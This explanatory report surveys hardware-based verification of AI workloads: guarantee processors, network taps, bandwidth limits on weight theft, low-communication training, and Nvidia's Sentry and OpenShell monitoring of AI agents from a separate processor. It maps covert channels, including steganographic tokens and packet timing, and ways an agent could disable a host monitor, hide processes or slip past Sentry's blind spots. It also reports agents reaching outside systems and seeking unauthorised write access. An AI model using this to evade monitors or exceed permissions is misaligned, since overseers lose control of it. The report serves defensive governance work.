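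The prover may worry that hidden tests will extract its secrets. The program can limit this risk by reporting only a one-bit result, pass or fail, and by blocking any request to read the weights. The verifier could also reveal its tests in advance, but the prover could then prepare the model to pass them.

### The flexHEG proposal

Some researchers want to add hardware whose main purpose is verification. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, called for chips that could check their own compliance with agreed rules and would permanently stop working if anyone tampered with them. The memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne worked out the technical options in more detail and argued that the idea would probably need large-scale deployment by 2027 to reach its full potential.

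The design centres on the guarantee processor, a small computer that checks whether the accelerator follows the rules. It could read the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, internal counters or power use. When a job complies, the processor signs a certificate confirming this without the details leaving the machine. Because the processor can be far simpler than an accelerator, its designers could publish the whole design and let each side compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different makers and letting the majority decide, so that one with a hidden flaw could not approve a forbidden job on its own.

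To check a job, the guarantee processor needs a description of what the accelerator is supposed to be doing. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour for ambitious research, the developer's software declares every operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample and compares the results. They suggest giving the guarantee processor about 1/192 of the power of a Blackwell GPU. Its checks would have the same rounding problem as any other re-computation.

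The volume of declarations could be a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne assume ten operations per second per accelerator and 1 KB per declaration, which comes to 1 GB per second for 100,000 accelerators. Ten operations per second looks far too low for inference. The GPU in Asad and Grunseid's test received about 185 launches every 4.5 milliseconds, or 41,000 per second. At that rate, the same cluster would produce about 4 TB of declarations per second, and the guarantee processors would have to summarise them in real time.

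Some rules allow very short summaries. Suppose an agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true number is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose listing each accelerator's count separately and sending the list with the data. A list covering a million accelerators would take about 30 MB.

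The guarantee processor sits inside a secure enclosure, which could surround one chip, a server or a whole rack. To verify past work, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering that an inspector can find. To prevent future violations as well, it must detect a break-in, for example through a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and disable the accelerator at once. The enclosure must also release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. A larger enclosure is easier to design, but any repair means opening it, and one successful break-in exposes every chip inside. Petrie and Aarne expect that states could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

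### The interlock and the network card

If a guarantee processor only receives reports from the accelerator, those reports could be false. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, which places the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator. The interlock can inspect or stop anything on that path and can encrypt what leaves. The guarantee processor then doesn't need to rely on the security of the accelerator's internal design, so it is easier to adapt to new chips.

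The closer the interlock is to the arithmetic units, the faster it has to work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations per second and exchange 900 GB per second over NVLink, so encrypting all of that traffic would take computing power equal to

900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75 / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3.4%

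of the chip's capacity. Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its HBM would take about 11%, and encrypting the PCIe traffic about 0.5%.

The network card, or network interface controller (NIC), is a candidate because it already sits on a data path with manageable traffic. Advanced cards handle up to 100 GB per second and contain encryption hardware and programmable processors. Data-centre operators can also replace the card without changing the accelerator. Amazon already uses its own network cards to isolate customers' virtual machines from each other.

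The card would not monitor all traffic, because GPUs in the same server or rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses it. The card could read the accelerator's memory directly, but confidential computing blocks such reads. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia might have to change this restriction. Large cloud companies have also built their own network cards and management systems, which would be expensive to replace.

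### From software changes to new silicon

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions. The time estimates below assume a well-funded project or, for new silicon, the chip designer's active help.

| Option | What changes | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs in a protected environment on the host | Available soonest | The prover can run other software instead |
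| Firmware | Code on processors already in the accelerator or network card | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Outsiders cannot easily audit closed chips |
| Retrofit | A new network card or plug-in device, with an enclosure | 2–4 years if integration is easy | An attacker may separate it from the accelerator |
| New silicon | A guarantee processor on the accelerator's board or chip | 3.7–7.9 years | It cannot protect chips already in use |

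The 2-to-4-year figure is for the full flexHEG design. Simpler firmware could arrive sooner, such as firmware that stops the accelerator unless it regularly receives a new licence. This would be harder to bypass than a rule in ordinary software because the accelerator runs only signed firmware, but the manufacturer would have to cooperate.

A licence also gives power to whoever issues it. Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to approve each change to the rules, so that no single government could shut down another's data centres. They also consider a minimum level of performance that nobody could revoke. But if that fallback had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the user's agreement.

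### Whether to rely on the AI chip itself

Baker and colleagues distinguish on-chip verification, which uses features inside the accelerator, from off-chip verification, which uses separate devices such as network taps and power sensors. Their main objection to the on-chip approach is that the same chip runs the work and checks it. Improving the checks may therefore require the manufacturer to delay or redesign the whole accelerator, which customers buy mostly for speed. One security expert they interviewed said it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security.

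Flaws are also hard to repair. Firmware updates can fix some of them, but not those in the circuits or in permanently stored code. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Security flaws are common enough to plan for. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technology. When Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders to report flaws.

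The objections are strongest when the verifier is a rival state, which may distrust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it. Current protected environments also aren't built to withstand a skilled attacker with unlimited physical access to the machine.

Still, only the chip can give direct evidence of the code and data it processed. A power meter can show that a GPU was busy but not which model it ran, and a network tap misses any work that stays within one server. Verifiers who use such devices have to infer the rest, so they can make mistakes or be deceived. Baker and colleagues accept that on-chip features offer the greatest transparency of any method they consider, and that existing features may turn out to be secure enough.

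Commercial demand also helps the on-chip approach. Companies want to protect their models from theft, so Nvidia has a reason to improve these features whether or not governments ask for verification. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described encrypted NVLink only as a possibility for Blackwell. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had measured it on eight GPUs.

When the verifier doesn't face a hostile state, as in domestic regulation, Petrie and Aarne think that software in a protected environment may be good enough, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break its own chips. A developer monitoring its own models has even less reason to worry about physical tampering, and can already use attestation to confirm that each server started with the approved monitor.

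Separate devices avoid the conflict with chip performance, and their makers can design them for security alone. But they also need mutual inspection, since the prover must be sure that a tap or sensor isn't being used to spy on it. A guarantee processor could be part of the accelerator chip or a separate device. On the chip, it would have the best access to data but would share the accelerator's supply chain and long replacement cycle. On a network card, it would be easier to inspect and replace but would have access to less data.

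For an agreement between rivals, it is better to compare evidence from the chip with evidence from outside it than to rely on either alone. If a prover found a flaw that let it forge workload certificates, a power meter outside the chip would still show more electricity use than the certified work should need, so the prover would have to deceive the meter as well.

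## Network links as places to observe and limit workloads

Like a power meter, a network tap collects evidence without relying on the chips at either end, but link traffic gives far more detail than a power reading. A frontier model is too large for one accelerator, so accelerators have to exchange data to train or run it, and most results must leave the building to be useful. A prover who wants to hide a large workload has to disguise this traffic or find another route for it. A verifier can also make some workloads impractical by slowing a link, even when nobody can read the packets.

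### What taps reveal at the edge and inside the cluster

North-south traffic contains prompts, answers, incoming training data and any model that the operator copies elsewhere. A verifier can check this traffic to find out whether everything that left the data centre came from declared work, but learns little about work whose results stay inside. Cankaya and colleagues therefore claim only that their north-south device would keep a prover from getting the results of secret work out. The device would not directly stop the work, and results that fit in a few bytes could still get out.

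East-west traffic contains the gradients, activations and KV caches that accelerators exchange, so it gives more direct evidence of what they are computing. Baker and colleagues sketch a scheme in which taps record random samples of everything that enters or leaves the accelerators, including the kernels they run. Secured chips then rerun some of those kernels to confirm that they do what the prover claims. The verifier must still show that the samples fit the declared program and no other, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. It could predict the traffic from the program or reconstruct the program from the traffic.

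The closer a tap is to the accelerator, the more it captures and the faster it has to work. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of training across several sites, reports that NVLink carries over 500 GB per second inside a server. InfiniBand, a common network standard for clusters, carries over 200 gigabits (25 GB) per second, and links between distant data centres may carry only hundreds of megabits per second. Baker and colleagues consider taps on NVLink or on the connection to HBM very difficult, because these links are proprietary, carry terabytes per second and, in the case of HBM, sit inside the chip's package. Links between servers carry about 100 GB per second and use more open standards. A tap that stored everything at that rate would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so it has to sample the data or process them immediately.

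A developer can learn a lot about its own east-west traffic without special taps. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) combines flow records from network switches with logs from NCCL, Nvidia's library for exchanging data between GPUs, so that the operator can match traffic to individual jobs and see details such as how often a job combines its gradients. A verifier could not trust these records, because the prover produces them.

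### The Secure Gateway Device step by step

Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device for every link between the cluster and the outside world. The device usually sits just behind the gateway that removes the outside encryption, so it handles unencrypted data. A large site would probably divide the work among many devices, perhaps one for each group of several thousand accelerators.

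When a reply is on its way to a user, the device first cleans the packet's header. Network protocols let computers choose some header values freely, and a prover could hide a message in them, so the device replaces these values with random ones. It also sets any padding to zero. It keeps a table of the replacements, at about 200 bytes per connection, so that later packets still reach the right computer.

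Whoever chose the random values could also hide a message in them, so the prover and the verifier each supply a random number generator. Each generator commits to a number before either number is revealed, and the device then combines the two. As long as one side's number is truly random, the other side cannot control the result. The generators do this in advance to avoid delaying packets.

The device then holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry information. This can add 10 to 100 milliseconds of delay.

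It also hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre, for use in later challenges.

Both sides can check this process with passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two outputs. A splitter has no processor or software to reprogram. One splitter gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else went out. The verifier's hashing processor might still encode information in the timing of the hashes, so they pass through a re-timing stage that the prover controls. Another splitter after that stage lets the verifier confirm that the prover has not changed the hashes. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep the prover from interfering with the verifier's copy.

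The two sides therefore never have to agree on a processor that both trust. According to a survey by Ilhan and colleagues that the paper cites, such agreement would be hard because no single technique is enough to rule out tampering by a highly capable state during a chip's design or manufacture.

### Assumptions and remaining leaks

The design works only if every link that can carry data out of the cluster passes through such a device. Someone must physically monitor the site to rule out other connections, including unrecorded cables, radio transmitters and signals sent over power lines, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others.

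The full device has not been built. A software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while the 100,000-GPU cluster in the paper's storage estimate would send 320 gigabits per second. Stock exchanges and financial regulators already use programmable network taps that handle 10 to 400 gigabits per second, so the gap is less serious than it looks. By the paper's estimate, hashing 410 gigabits per second would take about 13% of the logic on a programmable chip that costs around $4,000. A small demonstration might cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The bigger uncertainty is whether the assembled parts would withstand skilled attackers.

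Cleaning headers does nothing about messages hidden in the model's own words. If a rerun tolerates small numerical differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry about 0.1 hidden bits. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could then leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. Rinberg and colleagues' estimate of more than 200 days assumed only about a terabyte of ordinary traffic per day. The new figure is a worst case, in which the prover controls every output and the cluster does nothing but inference. It still far exceeds the other leaks that the paper considers, such as faked hardware failures, which could carry about 1,000 bits a day.

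Exact reruns would close most of this gap. Alternatively, the server could send the device the model's scores for about 50 likely tokens, and the device could add a little noise and choose the token. The exchange would take microseconds, while computing a token takes about 30 milliseconds. Nobody has tested how this would affect the quality of the answers. The device does not limit hidden messages entering the data centre, since users can type anything.

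### How a bandwidth limit slows the theft of a model

A bandwidth limit works without anyone reading the traffic. One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, so over a link of 100 gigabits per second it leaves in

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 10<sup>11</sup> = 80 seconds

At 1 MB per second, the same transfer takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days. That would give a security team many chances to notice the transfer and cut the link, which it could hardly do within 80 seconds.

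A limit on outgoing data must leave room for ordinary replies. A server with eight GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second sends 64 KB per second if each token takes four bytes. With 200 bytes of packaging and text per token, it sends 3.2 MB per second. An operator could have the server send only token numbers and have the gateway add the packaging. If the server were then limited to 64 KB per second, stealing 1 TB would take about 181 days, compared with 3.6 days at 3.2 MB per second.

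This protects against an intruder who controls one or a few servers. The 100,000-GPU cluster has 12,500 servers, and their combined allowance is 800 MB per second even when they send only token numbers. An intruder who controlled all of them could take the model in 21 minutes, so a large site also needs checks on what the replies contain.

Limiting traffic in both directions would delay the operator's own work, because loading a new 1 TB model at 1 MB per second would also take 11.6 days. The operator could limit only outgoing traffic, or lift the limit under supervision when a new model arrives.

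### Limits on which accelerators can work together

Some proposals would limit network links to keep a prover from joining many accelerators into one large training cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds limits on bandwidth or delay in five.

The hardware would have to enforce the limit, because counting the accelerators in each declared job would not be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a prover who is effectively the only customer can split one large job into several that look harmless.

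O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit workloads through network links. The first is a fixed set, which is a group, or pod, of accelerators that exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. The chips would check for unauthorised changes and stop working if they found any. The second is an adjustable cap, under which each accelerator has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data only with chips it has authenticated, up to a maximum number. A regulator or another authorised body could raise or lower that number.

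Encryption could enforce either limit. If accelerators encrypted everything they sent and only approved devices received the keys, connecting an extra accelerator would be useless. Nvidia's newer servers already encrypt NVLink traffic, though for confidentiality rather than to limit cluster size.

Both schemes have practical problems. A host processor can identify the devices in its own server but may not have the layout of the whole cluster, and a switch receives information only from its direct neighbours. Accelerators fail regularly, so operators need a secure way to replace them, which is especially awkward for a fixed set. The limit must also cover slower routes through the host processor. Finally, the prover might be able to connect two clusters by compromising only a few devices.

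Another kind of limit restricts the direction of traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a data centre that stores a model's early layers on some chips and its later layers on others, with a network that carries data only from early to late. Inference mostly sends data in that direction, while training also has to send gradients back. If the model uses 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, the gradients at the boundary take 16 KB per token, while inference needs to return only each new token's ID, which takes about four bytes. A narrow return path could therefore allow inference and block ordinary training. It would probably require custom network equipment, and it is unclear how easily a prover could get around it.

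### Training with little communication

All these limits assume that training needs fast links, and that has become less true. DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets each copy of a model train alone for H steps instead of combining gradients after every one. The sites then average the changes in their weights:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ<sub>m</sub> (θ<sub>start</sub> − θ<sub>m</sub>)

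where M is the number of sites, θ<sub>start</sub> is the set of weights with which they all began the round, and θ<sub>m</sub> is the set that site m has reached. They use this average to update the shared model and begin another round. With H = 50, the sites exchange data once in the time that ordinary training would have done so 50 times.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, goes further by having each site exchange one part of the model at a time and keep training while the data travel. No site waits for a slow or broken one. The table gives the bandwidth needed, in the team's simulations, to keep accelerators computing 90% of the time when training a 5-billion-parameter model across two data centres.

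| Method | One-second steps | Five-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 104 Gb/s | 21 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit numbers | 1.7 Gb/s | 0.34 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit numbers | 0.43 Gb/s | 0.08 Gb/s |

The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of accelerators in four regions of the United States. Decoupled DiLoCo ran about as fast as it did with all the groups in one data centre, while ordinary training across the same regions was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because it did not try to reserve more bandwidth for ordinary training, as a company planning a large run would. In separate tests with 9-billion-parameter models, the two methods scored almost the same on text benchmarks (68.0 for Decoupled DiLoCo and 67.8 for ordinary training), and Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly lower on images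 (55.3 and 56.2).

The largest published run of this type is Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the run compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality and spent 94.5% of its time computing. The resulting model matched Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Training took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 1/140 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. These methods therefore work at a useful scale, but nobody has published a frontier-scale run that uses them.

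They also have drawbacks. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that communicating less makes the separate copies combine less well. In Rahman's simulation, this is usually the largest loss. It can leave as little as 15% of the computation effective with many sites, and as much as 90% with a few.

### Whether bandwidth limits are still worth having

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated a developer who spreads training over many small, unregistered sites connected by ordinary internet lines. The simulated runs exceeded every compute threshold in the laws and proposals Rahman considers, although the largest runs were extremely expensive. At 100 megabits per second, distributed training cost about three times as much as training in one place. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of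 the model to as many as 250 times more copies. Rahman considers the broad finding robust but the exact figures for the largest runs uncertain.

In the same simulation, cutting the bandwidth from 100 to 10 megabits per second raised the cost of the cheapest hardware for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations about 90-fold. A strict limit would therefore hinder such a developer, but Rahman argues that governments could not stop the developer from buying a fast internet connection. Monitoring internet traffic would not help much either, since most of it is encrypted and the run would need only ordinary volumes. Rahman expects more from chip tracking, whistleblower protection and rules that require clusters to register according to their memory as well as their computing power.

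A verifier can do more at a declared site, where it can inspect the link and the device that limits it, but the right limit is still hard to choose. Suppose two pods train copies of a 70-billion-parameter model and may exchange 1 MB per second. An uncompressed update at 16 bits per number is 140 GB and takes 39 hours to send, which makes ordinary training impractical. Covenant's 146-fold compression would shrink the update to between 1 and 2 GB, depending on whether that figure is relative to 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Sending it would then take roughly 16 to 32 minutes, and the pods could keep training in the meantime.

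But 1 MB per second is a tight limit for inference. At 200 bytes per token, it allows 5,000 tokens per second, the output of two or three GPUs. A limit loose enough for a busy chatbot would also leave room for compressed training updates. The verifier can still tell inference from training by checking the contents of the traffic as well as its volume, because a training update would not match the text that the declared model produces when somebody reruns it.

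Limiting the memory in each pod also restricts the size of the model that can be trained with the standard form of DiLoCo, because each site needs enough memory for a full copy of the model and the data structures used to train it. Splitting one copy across several sites would avoid that restriction, but Rahman's results for this arrangement are especially sensitive to assumptions about how well activations survive compression. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also leaves open whether methods like DiLoCo can reduce communication when several accelerators share a single copy of the model. It suggests that export controls could focus more on the links inside servers and on memory bandwidth.

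*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that the usefulness of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now run on a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need between sites. This is a strong argument against relying on a bandwidth limit alone to prevent training. The argument does not apply to bandwidth limits meant to prevent the theft of weights, because a thief needs the finished model almost intact and cannot compress it 146-fold.

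### What an interconnect designer could provide

Faster links make taps harder to build. An H100 can exchange 900 GB (7,200 gigabits) per second over NVLink, so copying all of that traffic would take 18 taps of 400 gigabits per second for every GPU. The designer of the interconnect could instead include a mirror port, an extra output on a switch that sends a copy of selected traffic to a monitor. Many ordinary network switches already have one. A mirror port would suit a developer, but a verifier would have to check that the switch left nothing out, for example by putting passive splitters on a random sample of links and comparing the two copies.

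Traffic on optical links is easier to copy than traffic on copper ones, because an optical splitter needs no electronics, whereas attaching a second receiver to a fast copper link disturbs the signal. The splitter takes some of the light, so the designer has to allow for a weaker signal. Light can also carry information that an ordinary receiver ignores, and a splitter passes that information on unchanged. Removing it requires an active device that receives the data and retransmits it as a new signal.

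Cankaya and colleagues suggest keeping encrypted links checkable by having the prover store the session keys that encrypt each connection, together with the readable records. The prover could release the keys to a secure checking facility after the connection has closed. A network card could do this automatically. The card should not let the prover choose the keys freely, because the choice could carry a message. The two sides might instead generate the keys jointly, as they do the random header values. Stored keys are also a target for theft, because anyone with the keys and a recording of the traffic could read it. As an alternative, Baker and colleagues mention leaving confidential computing off in normal operation and using it only for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware.

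Designers could also reduce what a tap has to clean. On the public internet, some header values must be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess them may be able to take over a connection. A closed network inside a cluster has more freedom, so its protocol could fix the padding, the size of messages and the order in which connections send them. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could require the prover to send specially formatted information to the taps during a job. For instance, if each message named its job and the layer it came from, the verifier would know which part of the declared program to compare it with.

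The network could also record the order in which messages arrive. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the trained model depends on which sites report in time for each update, so a verifier that reran the work without this information would get a different model. Google's system logs these events and can replay them to produce the same bits, even if the hardware behaves differently during the replay. The team built this for debugging and for experiments with simulated failures, but a verifier could use the same log to check a training run if taps or signed records confirmed the log.

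## Monitoring AI agents from a separate processor

Developers want an AI agent's monitor to keep working whatever happens to the agent's computer, as a device on a network link does when the computers at either end fail. An agent runs commands on the computer where it works, so it can disable or alter a monitor on the same computer. It might stop the monitor's process, edit its log or change its settings. It might also disable the monitor by accident, such as by using up the memory that both programs need. Nvidia describes the same weakness in ordinary security software, which anyone who takes over the host can tamper with.

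Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform in September 2026. One reason it gave was that agents under test at several laboratories had reached outside systems that year (Nvidia, 2026). The platform has two layers of control. The OpenShell software runs on the host processor and limits what an agent can do. Sentry is a monitor that runs on a BlueField-4, Nvidia's latest data processing unit (DPU), which has its own processor and memory.

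### OpenShell's limits on the host

OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that starts with no permissions. The operator then grants the access the task needs. According to Nvidia, the limits on file and network access also cover any code the agent writes and any program it starts.

A separate program, the supervisor, checks every request that leaves the sandbox. It can distinguish reading from writing, so an operator can let an agent read a code repository without letting it change anything. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and access keys and adds them to a request only after the request has passed its checks, so the agent never has them and can't leak them.

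The supervisor runs outside the agent's process, so nothing the model writes can override the supervisor's rules. But the two still share a computer. If an agent found a flaw in the operating system's kernel, the core program that keeps sandboxes apart, it might take over the supervisor too. Nvidia designed Sentry to keep working even if that happens.

### One request from the agent to the model

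In Nvidia's reference design, the program that drives the agent runs on Vera, Nvidia's server processor, and the model runs on GPUs. The BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model. Nvidia (2026) explains what Sentry does on that path, partly in a summary that one of its own AI models wrote.

Suppose an agent fixing a bug runs a test and sends the output to the model to ask what to do next. The encrypted request goes to a proxy, a program on the BlueField-4 that relays messages between the agent and everything outside. The agent's connection ends at the proxy, which decrypts and reads the request, then forwards it to the model over a second connection.

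The proxy checks the request against the operator's rules before passing it on. The rules can cover both the request's destination and the software that sent it. For example, a rule might accept requests only from a container (the package of programs in which the agent runs) whose hash is on an approved list.

Specialised AI models can also check the text for signs that the agent has drifted from its task. Depending on the results, Sentry lets the request through, blocks it or quarantines the agent. It keeps a tamper-evident record on the card and can supply signed measurements to the operator's security team.

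The model's reply, which contains the agent's next command, returns through the same proxy, so Sentry has a chance to block a harmful command before the agent runs it. Closing the path also cuts the agent off from its model, without which it can't plan anything new. Programs it has already started would keep running, though, so these must also be stopped on the host. An agent that found a route to another capable model could also continue.

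### What memory introspection adds

An operator can't always tell from the traffic alone which program on the host produced a request. Sentry therefore includes a service called Argus, which reads parts of the host's memory from the card. This technique, called memory introspection, needs no monitoring software on the host. Nvidia's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), a guide for the older BlueField-3, lists what Argus reports, including each new process, the hashes of running programs and their libraries, and any reverse shell.

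A reverse shell is a connection that a compromised computer opens to an outsider, who can then type commands on it. The connection may look like ordinary web traffic on the network, but Argus can find the process behind it in the host's memory, and reports the addresses at both ends and the number of bytes sent. Similarly, if an agent replaced an approved program with an altered copy, the requests might look the same, but the program's hash would change.

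However, Argus reads memory that the host writes. An agent that controlled the kernel might remove a program from the list of running processes, and Argus could then read a false list. Nvidia calls Sentry trustworthy even when the host isn't. This claim is more convincing for the monitor's own code and for network traffic than for the contents of the host's memory. A hidden program still has to send packets to affect anything outside the machine, and the card can block them.

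Memory introspection probably also conflicts with confidential computing. If the agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, Argus would need special permission to read anything but encrypted data.

### Why a larger classifier runs beside the traffic

A check is inline if the request waits for its result, and out-of-band if the request continues while the monitor examines a copy. An inline check can prevent a harmful action, while an out-of-band check can only limit the damage afterwards. Nvidia also uses "out-of-band" to mean running outside the host, so it calls Sentry as a whole out-of-band even though its proxy is inline.

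Inline checks by large models take too long for agents that call their model often. The trade news site VentureBeat reported an early Nvidia figure of about half a second of extra delay for a set of guard models. Wu and colleagues' coding agents averaged 157 rounds per task, so one such check per round would add

157 × 0.5 = 78.5 seconds

to each task. Checking the model's replies as well would double that.

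A DPU would be slower still, because it has much less computing power than a GPU. The BlueField-3 that Tetrate, a networking software company, used for its benchmarks has 16 Arm processor cores and 32 GB of memory. An optimistic estimate for those cores is a trillion operations per second in total. WWT, a technology reseller, cites Nvidia's claim that the BlueField-4 has six times the computing power, which would be six trillion operations per second. A guard model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. The table gives the resulting times on a BlueField-4 for one agent with the average context in Wu and colleagues' traces.

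| Guard model | Reading the 429 new tokens | Reading all 32,700 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.09 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| 8 billion parameters | 1.1 seconds | 87 seconds |

If the guard model keeps its own KV cache from earlier rounds, it needs to process only the new tokens. For a model built like LLaMA-3 8B, that cache takes about 4.3 GB per agent at this length. The weights take another 16 GB, so a card with 32 GB of memory would have room for three agents' caches. A small classifier could therefore run inline on the card, but a large one should run on a GPU elsewhere that receives a copy of the traffic. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit rate could process the whole context with the 8-billion-parameter model in about half a second.

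Operators can mix the two approaches. They might make the agent wait for the large model's verdict before it deletes data or spends money, and let its other actions proceed. They also have to decide whether a classifier may quarantine an agent without human approval. False alarms add up over a long task, as they do with probes. At a rate of 0.1% per check, 157 independent checks would interrupt about 15% of harmless tasks. A rule that forbids a particular destination doesn't have this problem, since it produces the same result every time.

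A classifier on the card is also limited to text. It can't use the model's activations, as a probe inside the model does, because they never cross this link. It also can't recover the model's reasoning if the provider hides it from customers. One of the platform's stated principles is that an agent should have more authority when its reasoning is more visible, so an operator who follows it would give an agent with hidden reasoning fewer permissions.

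### What Sentry needs from the hardware

Sentry can inspect only the traffic that passes through its card. WWT explains that the BlueField-4 handles a server's Ethernet and storage traffic, while separate network cards, called ConnectX-9, handle InfiniBand traffic between GPU servers. Argus can report some facts about InfiniBand connections from the host's memory, but the proxy can't read their contents. ConnectX-9 cards also carry the customers' workload traffic in Nvidia's largest Vera Rubin systems.

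This matters less when agents run on dedicated Vera servers with one route out. For GPU servers, Nvidia offers BlueField Astra (unrelated to OpenAI's model), which puts the ConnectX-9 cards under the DPU's control. Without relying on the host's operating system, the DPU can then decide which machines may communicate, though this is a much weaker safeguard than reading what they send.

The card also does other work. According to Nvidia, its memory holds network queues, access policies and information about where KV caches are stored, so a monitor has to share that memory. Encryption alone can take up much of the processor's time. Sentry's proxy is based on Envoy, an open-source proxy. Tetrate, which sells software based on Envoy, reports that it doubled Envoy's throughput in its own benchmark by moving encryption from the BlueField-3's processor cores to its network hardware. If the cores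 were the bottleneck, they had been spending about half their time on encryption.

The proxy can read encrypted traffic only if the agent's software on the host accepts the proxy's certificate in place of the destination's, and some programs reject it. An agent could also encrypt a file before uploading it, and the proxy would then be unable to read the file even after decrypting the connection. The operator can block uploads that the proxy can't read, but this also blocks some legitimate ones. The proxy handles every agent's prompts in readable form, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

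Finally, Sentry runs only on supported hardware, while OpenShell can be adapted to Arm and Intel processors, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*. Nvidia builds a BlueField-4 into every compute server of its Vera Rubin generation, so customers with older machines would need new equipment. The company also promotes the architecture for desktop computers such as the DGX Spark, but if an agent and its model run on the same desktop, their messages need not cross a network card.

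### The evidence for Nvidia's claims

Nvidia says that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its software boundary. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports the company's figure without giving test conditions. There seems to be no published independent test of Sentry.

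The figure is plausible for a simple rule, because a processor on the network path can drop a forbidden packet almost at once. It is less informative about harmful behaviour that breaks no rule, because detecting that behaviour may take far longer than stopping the agent. At the BlueField-3's maximum of 400 gigabits per second, an agent could send 250 MB in five milliseconds and 25 GB in the half-second that a guard model might need.

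According to IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026), Nvidia also claims that Sentry increases the number of agents a system can run by up to 20%. The gain presumably comes from moving security work off the host. A buyer can't tell how much of the gain to expect without a description of the system Nvidia used for comparison.

Nvidia also ran the OpenShell test described in Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. In twelve sessions totaling nine hours, agents tried to gain permission to write to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent changed the repository.

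One error in 416 is a rate of 0.24%, though a sample of this size can't rule out a true rate of 1%. OpenShell had only one mistaken approval to catch, and that proposal was malformed, so it isn't clear whether OpenShell would have stopped a well-formed one. The test also didn't involve an agent that had already taken over the host, which is the situation Nvidia built Sentry for.

Anyone can download OpenShell, which has an open-source licence. Sentry's availability is less clear. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the whole reference architecture was available, but this is a blueprint from which other companies build systems, and Sentry is an optional part of it. Nvidia's product page describes Sentry but gives no release date or separate download.

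### Wrong policies and harmful actions that the rules allow

Sentry enforces the operator's policy even if the policy is wrong. For example, an operator might give an agent access to a reporting service without realising that the service can also change payroll records. OpenShell's policy prover uses formal logic to check whether an agent's permissions stay within limits that the operator has defined. If the permissions exceed those limits, the prover can produce a specific action that would break them. It takes into account access that comes through other services, so it could find the route to the payroll records if someone had described the reporting service correctly and the operator had put payroll off limits.

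An agent can cause harm even under a correct policy. A coding agent needs permission to change code, and it can use that permission to insert a security flaw. An agent that answers customers can give them false information. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry as a safety net that enforces preset boundaries and can't prevent every harmful action.

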